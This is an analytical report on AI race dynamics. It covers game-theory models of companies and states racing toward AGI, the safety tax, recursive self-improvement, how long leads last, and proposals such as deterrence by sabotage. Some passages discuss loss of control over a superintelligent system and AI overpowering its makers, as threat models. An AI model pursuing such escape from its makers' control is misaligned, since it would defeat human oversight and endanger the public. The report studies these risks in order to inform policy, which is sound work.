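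In an invented example, two firms could each build an AGI that has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the AGI succeeds, the firm that builds it first gains $60 billion and the other gains nothing. A catastrophe costs each firm $100 billion. The first firm to build AGI therefore has an expected loss of $20 billion, and the other has an expected loss of $50 billion. If both race with equal chances of winning, each expects to lose $35 billion. If one withdraws and the other continues, the one that withdraws expects to lose $50 billion. Each firm therefore prefers to race if the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

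The example assumes that withdrawing doesn't make the other firm more careful. If it responded by lowering the risk of catastrophe below 35%, withdrawing would be the better choice. The authors expect some response of this kind. They find that a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer pace may lead its competitors to slow down too, which would leave all of them better off. Gan is less optimistic, since the rivals in his main example slow down only part of the way.

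More resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but they can also make it safer. When there are few firms, each can use extra resources for safety as well as speed, so limiting access to computing power could make AGI less safe. Once the number of firms exceeds the critical market size, extra resources increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita also suggests, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that companies may support industry-wide regulation because it would relieve them of the pressure to keep up with rivals.

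These results weaken the argument that fear of a catastrophe will keep developers careful. A firm may understand the danger and race anyway, because staying out gives it little protection. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model that treats waiting as an investment option. He argues that the race will stop only if developers themselves bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile for them. A narrow product could create the same incentive to race only if its failure would also ruin competitors who didn't build it.

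### Whether safety work slows a developer down

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution reduces speed, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that safety and speed compete for the same resources. One objection is that customers want AI that does what they ask, so safety work may make a product better. Commenting on the Armstrong model under *ai arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that teams need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also reject the idea that making AI development safer necessarily slows it down. They mainly propose that governments build up the ability to regulate before they need to use it. This might place little burden on developers, but it doesn't show that safety work inside a company takes little time or few resources.

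Safety training sometimes makes a model worse at other tasks. Researchers have measured this loss directly and call it the safety tax or alignment tax. For models that reason step by step, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance improves.

The tax can be substantial. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Lin and colleagues, who found that training a model on human feedback made it worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made it safer also did more damage to its other abilities. The survey adds that methods for reducing the tax have worked but leave a slight loss.

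Much seems to depend on how developers train the model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes part of the safety tax to safety examples written by people or other models, which don't match how the model being trained normally reasons, and rewrites the examples to fit. The paper also describes experiments in which shorter reasoning in the examples gave a better balance of safety and ability, and a method that leaves the parts of the model most important for reasoning unchanged. Conversely, Li and colleagues found that training a model to reason step by step can badly damage its safety.

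Making a model safer may barely reduce its performance if developers start early enough. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added artificial texts to a model's initial training data to make it better behaved from the start. This had only a marginal effect on its general abilities and required no new algorithms. The researchers expect developers to adopt safety techniques more readily when they are easy to use and do little harm to performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate models, concludes that they should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

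Safety training that barely slows teams down would make the race safer, but perhaps less than one might expect. In the Armstrong model, it reduces risk only if it takes teams beyond the safety level they would have chosen anyway. In the earlier case of five teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the teams choose a safety level of 0.4. Suppose they could reach 0.3 without losing any speed, and that further precautions slowed them as much as before. They would still choose 0.4, so they would all go faster and the risk would stay at 60%. If they could reach 0.6 without losing speed, they would stop there, and the risk would fall to 40%.

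The safety tax also covers only part of the cost of a safety commitment, because it measures a model's performance after training but not the weeks a company spends on testing or the sales it loses by holding back a release. A model that is slightly worse at mathematics but more reliable might sell better, so a measurable tax doesn't always mean a commercial loss. But even a training method with no tax would not reduce the cost of withholding a finished model that failed its tests. The objection is therefore stronger for work that fixes faults customers notice than for promises to delay a release.

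In Gan's model, labs still have a reason to race even when safety research is very productive. If the same effort produced twice as much safety knowledge, the probability of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75% to about 32%. But because going faster would then be less dangerous, the labs would devote 95% of their computing power to capability research, and the probability would be 44%.

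## Whether the first developer of a general system would keep its lead

Gan's figure for how much a head start improves a lab's odds is an assumption, so it can't show whether a real lead would last. People who expect a lasting lead usually give one of two reasons. The leader's AI could speed up its research so much that rivals never catch up. Or the leader could sell one system in so many markets, so quickly, that its income outgrows everyone else's. Others argue that customers adopt new technology too slowly for a lead of a few months to be worth much.

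### AI that speeds up AI research

Better training methods let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model can help researchers find still better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this loop would become strong enough for progress to keep getting faster even if the developer adds no staff or chips.

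The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single scale of AI capability. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. It also uses up the easier discoveries, so researchers need about twice as much effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The loop in which better models speed up research can therefore sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Below that, progress slows unless the company keeps adding people and computing power.

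The actual figure seems to be at most about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% per point. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers don't provide.

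This conclusion is uncertain. The 15% threshold assumes that training efficiency triples every year, but the same paper lists a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. With that figure, and all else equal, the threshold would be about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain is only about 4% per point. The loop appears to be getting stronger, though. Anthropic judged that one of its own models made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

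Rivals with similar models would have similar self-sustaining loops, so a loop would not automatically keep one company ahead. But it could make a short lead matter more. The best models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a rival three months behind trails by about 3.5 points. If progress became four times faster, the same delay would leave it about 14 points behind. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such an acceleration could turn small differences in skill between developers into large differences in power.

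The loop might also speed up only part of the work of building a general system. AI helps most with tasks whose results a computer can check, so a developer could pull far ahead in software and mathematics without a comparable lead in the harder-to-check work that many customers pay for. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already runs at half of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. Developers may also have to wait for chips to test new ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

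### One system in many markets

Sales can also create a feedback loop, in which revenue pays for chips and data, these produce a better model, and the better model brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI companies. Generality should strengthen the effect, because a developer can sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and hospitals, whereas a company that sells fraud detection has a limited number of banks to sell to.

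AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which supports predictions of rapid market capture. But investors still fund most of the developers' spending, so a company in second place can keep up for as long as investors believe in it. Higher sales therefore give the leader less of an advantage than they would if developers funded their spending from revenue.

Customers also keep much of the value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose study Cunningham and colleagues cite, asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The total was substantially more than the developers earn. As long as some competition keeps prices down, customers would keep that surplus whichever company came first, so it doesn't add to the reward for being first.

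### Slow adoption

Fast progress in the laboratory may take a long time to reach customers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start using the products, and eventually people change how they live and work to benefit from them. He stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

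Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields even if language models keep improving quickly, according to the magazine Prospect. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it often failed with real patients. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

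Slow adoption reduces the value of a short lead sharply, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a general system will eventually earn M dollars a year, customers adopt it at a steady pace over T years, and its developer has no rivals for the first L years. The developer's sales before rivals arrive are then

M × L² / (2T).

A longer lead increases the developer's sales in two ways, by giving it more time to sell and more customers to sell to. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical market worth $100 billion a year.

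| Lead | Time until full adoption | Sales before rivals arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 years | $0.6bn |
| 4 months | 1 year | $5.6bn |
| 3 years | 10 years | $45bn |

The formula leaves out customers who stay with the first developer after rivals arrive, so it understates the prize where switching is difficult.

A survey of more than 5,000 business executives by Yotzov and colleagues, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, supports the slow view. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But the survey is weak evidence of how businesses would respond to AGI, and a firm may use AI every day without noticing a change in its overall productivity.

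In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained more from technologies such as electricity by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them first. If so, a country that reached AGI second but adopted it faster could gain more from it than the country that reached it first.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that AI must therefore resemble past technologies. A system able to do most office work could, for example, also do much of the work of getting itself adopted, such as connecting itself to a company's software. It would be less able to shorten a hospital trial that has to follow patients for a year.

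The argument from slow adoption also barely applies inside AI companies, which can use their own models as soon as the models work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A developer could therefore gain a large technical lead while hospitals and banks were still testing an older model.

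### How long leads last now

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

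Seven weeks may understate how long a company can lead, because a model can lose its place to its own successor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, outscored its GPT-5.4 Pro seven weeks after the older model's release. But the leading companies' scores are also close. Epoch gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, 161.0, a difference of about a week's progress at 14 points a year. Newer rankings show no return to long leads. By 20 November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models on its own index, had ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second.

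Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have also stayed close behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average lag of three months in October 2025. However, at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the closed models' lead may be longer than the four-month average suggests. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro overlaps with its range for Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models of that spring.

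In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong takes the narrowing gaps between models as a sign that AI is not a winner-take-all market. If the top model's edge over the others has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, he expects the money to go to companies that help businesses use their own data. Percentages on an abstract scale like the ECI are hard to interpret, but the point doesn't depend on them, because a company might build a lasting position from its products and its customers' data even if its model were no better than its rivals'.

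The gap between countries has lasted longer. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. A lead can therefore be small and still last for years, which might matter more to a government than to a company whose customers can switch suppliers.

Most of these measurements are evidence that a lead is hard to keep. The ECI has also risen steadily since September 2024, with no sign of self-sustaining acceleration, even though developers kept adding computing power. But the ECI can't measure a lead if the developer keeps its best model private. Past leads would also be a poor guide if the research loop became much stronger, because each month of lead would then mean a larger difference in capability.

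### How the length of a race affects safety

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows why it matters whether developers are competing for a near or distant prize. In its model, a safe team needs W rounds of development to finish the race and pays a cost c in each round. An unsafe team avoids this cost and works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. In each round, the teams split a benefit b from sales of their current products in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

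A team that never takes precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If others discover that a team is unsafe, it also earns nothing that round. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When two teams compete, safe play is more likely to take over if it earns more than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents.

Han and colleagues call a race short if the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b. Sales along the way then hardly matter. Two safe teams each earn B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams split the same prize sooner, so each earns sB/(2W) per round unless it suffers a setback. Both teams are therefore better off if both are safe, provided that

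p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe team that faces a safe one wins the whole prize and earns sB/W per round, while the safe team gets none of it. Against an even mix of opponents, the safe strategy earns an average of B/(4W), and the unsafe one earns 3sB/(4W) multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback, 1 − p. Safe play comes out ahead only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is between them, unsafe play spreads even though all teams would earn more if they all played safe. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because it takes only one unsafe team to beat all the safe ones.

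In a long race, B/W is much smaller than b, so teams care mainly about sales in each round. Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which starts with safe play and then copies the opponent's previous move. The table shows how large the risk of a setback must be for each kind of safe play to spread. The long-race figures follow from Han and colleagues' formulas with s = 1.5, b = 4 and c = 1.

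| Race | Chance of exposure per round | Safety pays everyone more above | Always-safe play spreads above | Conditional play spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, two teams | Any | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| Short, five teams | Any | 33% | 94% | 94% |
| Long, two teams | 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| Long, two teams | 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% |

Exposure makes little difference in a short race, because an unsafe team that is exposed loses only one round's sales and keeps its chance at the prize. In a long race with a 50% chance of exposure, safe play spreads even if unsafe teams never suffer setbacks. Customers and regulators who punish unsafe products therefore have far more influence when no large prize is near. Conditional play also works better in a long race, because a team has lost only one round's sales when it discovers that its opponent is unsafe, whereas in a short race it has already lost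 the prize.

The number of rounds matters only relative to the size of the prize. With W = 100 and b = 4, a prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per round, and teams race for it. If rivals could match the winner so quickly that the prize fell to 40, it would be worth only 0.4 per round, and the teams would behave as they do in a long race. So if arriving first brought no lasting advantage, AGI could be close without causing a short race in this sense.

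The model counts only the teams' earnings, so it is of limited use for judging catastrophic risk. Han and colleagues suggest that governments should encourage risk-taking when companies are more cautious than their own earnings justify. That advice makes sense for an experiment that endangers only the company's investment, but not for one that endangers the public. In an extension of the model, setbacks also reduce or eliminate the earnings of safe opponents. This doesn't change the short-race thresholds, because a safe team that has lost the prize has few other earnings to lose. A real catastrophe could harm that team much more than the loss of its earnings from the race. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that AGI may require progress on several problems with different timescales, which a single race can't represent.

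Competitors also differ in influence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models teams in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. In short races, unsafe play is less common in these networks than when every team competes with every other, but it doesn't disappear. Well-connected teams take part in more contests and earn more in total, so others copy them. In long races, making the best-connected team in a population of 1,000 always play safe was usually enough to make the rest play safe too.

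This result is hopeful for companies that want to lead by example, but may not apply to developers of general systems. The teams in the model differ in their connections but can all work equally fast. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's earnings by its number of connections, most of the benefit disappears. The few companies at the frontier also compete directly with one another, so their situation is closer to the original model than to a large network with a few hubs.

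### Short leads and the next release

Short leads make it less valuable to reach AGI first, but they can intensify competition over each release. Even in the long race that Han and colleagues describe, an unsafe team takes 60% of each round's sales when it competes with a safe one. With the table's values and no exposure, the unsafe team earns 2.4 per round, while the safe team earns 0.6 after paying for its precautions. Epoch AI likewise expects pressure on companies to keep building better models, or to excel at other services, because a fixed level of capability gives them no lasting market advantage.

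A developer that is a year ahead can spend two months testing a model and still release it first, but one that is only seven weeks ahead can't. The second developer is then tempted to shorten its tests a little before every release, which could add up to much weaker testing. Releases may also be getting more frequent. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis observed that Google was still speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

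Short leads make a delay easier to recover from. If a company can catch up within a few months, it loses some sales by missing one release but can still compete. Long pauses are harder to recover from, because the company has to keep paying for computing power and persuade investors that it will catch up.

A general model puts more business at stake in each release than a narrow one, because a single improvement can attract customers in many industries. How much more depends on whether customers switch when another company takes first place. Businesses that have built a model into their software may stay with it for several releases, in which case its developer would lose little business by falling out of first place for seven weeks.

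## Whether states would race for a decisive military advantage

The argument that AGI would set off a race between states usually rests on the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to prevail over all others. A government that believes its rival could gain such an advantage may fear coming second more than it fears an accident. A government may also value a lead of a few months more than a company whose customers adopt new systems slowly would, because a war can end within that time.

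In a passage of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. They compare this fear of falling behind to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### Why breadth could matter in war

A narrow military system usually improves one part of an operation, and an opponent can often counter it. If a program spots missile launchers in satellite pictures, for example, the other side can hide the launchers, move them more often or build decoys.

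A general system could help with intelligence, cyber operations, weapons design and command at the same time, and these gains would multiply. Suppose destroying a mobile launcher takes three steps: finding it, disabling the network that would warn its crew, and hitting it before it moves. If each step works half the time, an attack destroys 12.5% of the launchers. A narrow system that raises the success rate of one step to 90% brings the total to 22.5%. A general system that raises all three to 90% brings it to 73%. The figures are invented and the calculation assumes the steps are independent, but the example shows how breadth itself could add military value.

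Rendall and colleagues list the advances that worry analysts most. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through, and either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. AI might also help attackers more than defenders, for instance by making it easier to invent biological weapons.

### A game between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the fear of coming second as a simple game between two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff, A. The other can still adopt the technology later, so it receives a smaller payoff, B.

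If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than 50%. If either country accelerates, both also suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to build weapons, or a war between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival stays careful therefore gains

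(0.5 − x)(A − B)

in expected value, and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, both countries accelerate whatever they expect the other to do, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the gain, two careful countries have no reason to change course.

The table shows the two countries' expected payoffs in an invented case where being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains 0.25 × 80 = 20. Each cell lists country 1's payoff, then country 2's.

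| Country 1 | Country 2 | Shared danger costs 10 | Shared danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30, 70 | 10, 50 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70, 30 | 50, 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

With a danger of 10, country 1 gets 70 instead of 60 by accelerating against a careful rival, and 50 instead of 30 by accelerating against a fast one. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50. With a danger of 30, accelerating against a careful rival lowers country 1's payoff from 60 to 50, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that stays careful while its rival accelerates gets only 10.

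In the second case, the outcome depends on trust. Under the game's payoffs, a country should stay careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is more than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. That threshold is two in three when the danger, c, is 30, and falls to one in five when c is 100. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, because a government that can check its rival's programme relies less on the rival's promises.

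Here too, the ratio of the stakes matters, not their size. A decisive advantage would change that ratio by widening the gap between first and second place. Abraham and colleagues assume that even the loser gains something from AGI, but B would be negative for a state that expected to be conquered or coerced if it lost. If B were −100 in the example, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 20 to 50, and a danger of 30 would no longer be enough to keep the countries careful.

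### What could keep both countries careful

Because governments can revise their plans, Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and the countries collect smaller returns until it does. The countries might agree to stay careful, with both accelerating permanently if either cheats. A country that cheats then gets a head start for only one round, and it shares the danger because AGI will be developed in an accelerated race.

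When the danger is 10, restraint fails if the countries choose only once, but it can hold if they choose repeatedly. Suppose that in each round before AGI arrives, each country gets 3 if both choose the same pace, while a country that accelerates alone gets 5 and its rival gets 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, the formula gives an expected gain from cheating of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, which is less than the danger of 10, so the agreement holds. If the chance is 50%, the expected gain is 11, which exceeds the danger, so each country has reason to cheat. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as its arrival becomes more likely.

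The agreement depends on each country noticing when the other cheats. It is also easier to sustain if careful development earns more in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues suggest this might happen if minor accidents caused by haste provoked a public backlash that slowed the country that was hurrying. Without a penalty like this, the faster country would probably earn more from its current products, and both governments would be tempted to hurry long before AGI arrived.

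The game is more pessimistic than it needs to be because it assumes that a single accelerating country creates the whole danger, even if the careful one reaches AGI first. A country whose rival accelerates therefore adds no risk by accelerating too. If the danger arose only when the winner had accelerated, a country in the example would do better to stay careful even against an accelerating rival once the danger exceeded 80. In the original game, no danger is large enough to have that effect. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if the danger depended on how many countries accelerated. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), presents a game that adds risks that build up over time and could create conditions for cooperation.

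The game also treats the two countries as identical, with the same information and view of the stakes. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about spreading them through its economy. A government focused on spreading models would see less difference between first and second place. It might still speed up development because it expected its rival to, so each government's beliefs about its rival matter as much as its own ambitions.

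In the game, AGI would put more pressure on safety commitments than narrow AI does if the gap between first and second place grew faster than the danger. Nothing in the game establishes that it would. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a break with existing AI that brings materially different payoffs, but whether the gap would outgrow the danger depends on facts about weapons and armies.

### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

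The argument that AGI could give a state a decisive advantage starts from the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. A state that entered such a period slightly ahead might soon have weapons its rivals could not understand. In work on AGI and national security cited by Abraham and colleagues, Mitre and Predd, also at RAND, consider whether AGI could produce a "wonder weapon" of this sort.

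Nuclear weapons make a decisive military advantage very hard to achieve. In the launcher example, destroying 73% of a hundred nuclear launchers would leave 27 able to retaliate. Even if each of the three steps worked 99% of the time, about three would survive. Few governments would knowingly risk retaliation from even three launchers, so an attacker would need to be nearly certain in advance of near-perfect success, without having been able to rehearse the attack on the real target.

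A nuclear power would also respond to attempts to disarm it. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that its countermeasures could succeed and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues report his argument but don't accept it as settled. They think that people trying to predict how a mind far beyond ours would attack a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas trying to predict how humans could defeat them. That is a fair reason for humility, but it supports neither view. AI might also make nuclear forces easier to protect, as one writer they cite suggests.

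Turning better software into military power also takes time because, as sceptics such as Fearon point out, even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have much effect. American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months. If both countries took five years to turn a new design into a working weapon, the American weapon would still arrive only seven months earlier. The United States would gain a decisive advantage only if a seven-month lead were enough to win a war and it were willing to fight or threaten one in that time. Espionage could shorten that lead. Cyberattacks are the main exception to the production delay because they need no factories, though an attacker would still have to disable almost an entire nuclear arsenal at once.

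These objections are strong if the lead is short and steady, but weaker if it grows quickly. Automated factories might also shorten the time needed to produce weapons. AGI could give a state a decisive advantage, but there is little evidence so far of self-sustaining acceleration, so nobody can yet estimate well how likely this is.

A government may act on the mere possibility of a decisive military advantage. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments could look at the same models and reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that both might then enter a war expecting to win. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a state quicker to fire in a crisis.

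A military advantage too small to be decisive could also put pressure on safety commitments. If AGI made logistics, intelligence and cyber defence somewhat better, states would want it early, just as they want better aircraft. But coming second would be tolerable, so a government would have less reason to accept a large risk of disaster to avoid it.

### Why the race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, would be a mistake. They accept that the first state to develop it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. These two assumptions might persuade the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from them.

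- A rival that expects to lose its security has a reason to attack before the leader finishes, so the race makes war between great powers more likely.
- A system strong enough to defeat any state may be too strong for its own makers to control, and haste leaves them less time to learn how.
- A government or company with power over every foreign rival could also overpower courts, legislatures and voters at home, which would undermine liberal democracy.

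On this argument, a larger military advantage from superintelligence would give states more reason to race but also more reason for caution, because rivals would have more reason to attack and the system would pose more danger to its makers. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it doubts that the other will hold back. In the RAND game, this corresponds to the case with a danger of 30. Popular accounts usually assume a prisoner's dilemma instead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a typical statement of that view, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," and disputes it.

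The conclusion doesn't follow for every government that wants to win. Leaders may believe that AI will decide wars and that their own engineers can control it, and so see only part of the danger. They may also doubt that a rival would risk a nuclear war over a computer program. Katzke and Futerman's argument is better as advice to governments than as a prediction of what they will do, because it would restrain leaders only if they recognised all the consequences of their own assumptions.

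Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for racing on safety grounds. He wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment, spend part of the lead on safety work, and use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. The Armstrong model partly supports this, but only if the lead is large.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would stay passive while the United States builds a system that could overpower it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration regards safe superintelligence as a priority.

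Several of the objections that Rendall and colleagues raise come from *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, divert time and money from safety research, and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Espionage might also erase the lead that the race was meant to secure. Later, better algorithms could let other actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so winning might not bring lasting safety. That possibility also counts against slowing down, because an agreement between two states would not bind everyone who could later afford to build such a system.

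In the same volume as Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable by bringing clarity sooner, while Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster. They disagree partly about timing. If the years of uncertainty before AGI are the most dangerous, there is a case for shortening them, but doing so also leaves less time to make the system safe.

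### The threat of sabotage

States might keep each other from racing without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence by sabotage, in which each state knows that its rivals would damage its AI projects if it came close to a decisive lead. A rival could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. If everyone expected this, an attempt to race ahead would achieve little.

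In the RAND game, sabotage would reduce the gain from accelerating. In the example, a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. Suppose its rival has a 60% chance of sabotaging it, which would put the two back on equal terms. The accelerating country's chance of being first falls to 60%, and its gain from accelerating falls from 20 to 8. That gain is smaller than a danger of 10, so restraint becomes stable where it would otherwise fail. The calculation assumes that sabotage costs nothing and never starts a war.

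The threat works only if rivals can see a decisive lead coming, have the means to stop it, and can persuade the leader that they will use them. Rendall and colleagues, like other critics, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing data centres might work better, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over what looks like harmless computing.

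If the leader's AI were visibly improving itself, rival states might become more willing to risk war to stop it. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to stop the Soviet Union from placing missiles nearby. States have also fought preventive wars because they feared that a rival was about to become too strong. An AI race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

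Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is least reliable as a deterrent when it matters most. While superintelligence seems remote, officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction and leave each other's projects alone. Once it seems near, a rival may have only weeks in which an attack could still help, and it may mistake ordinary progress for a breakthrough. A state that expects sabotage also has reason to hide and disperse its data centres, which makes it harder for others to verify that it is being careful and could weaken the trust that restraint depends on.

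Another response is to reduce the fear of coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States build up resilience and the means to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of AI development. In the RAND game, this would narrow the gap between A and B. It would not require trust or an attack, although a rival might find it hard to tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

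### What Washington and Beijing say

Donald Trump has described the stakes of AI competition in the same terms as the theory. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He said some regulation might be needed but did not specify any, and he blamed "negative forces" for warning about things he said would not happen.

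China's government avoided both the language of a race and the proposal to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

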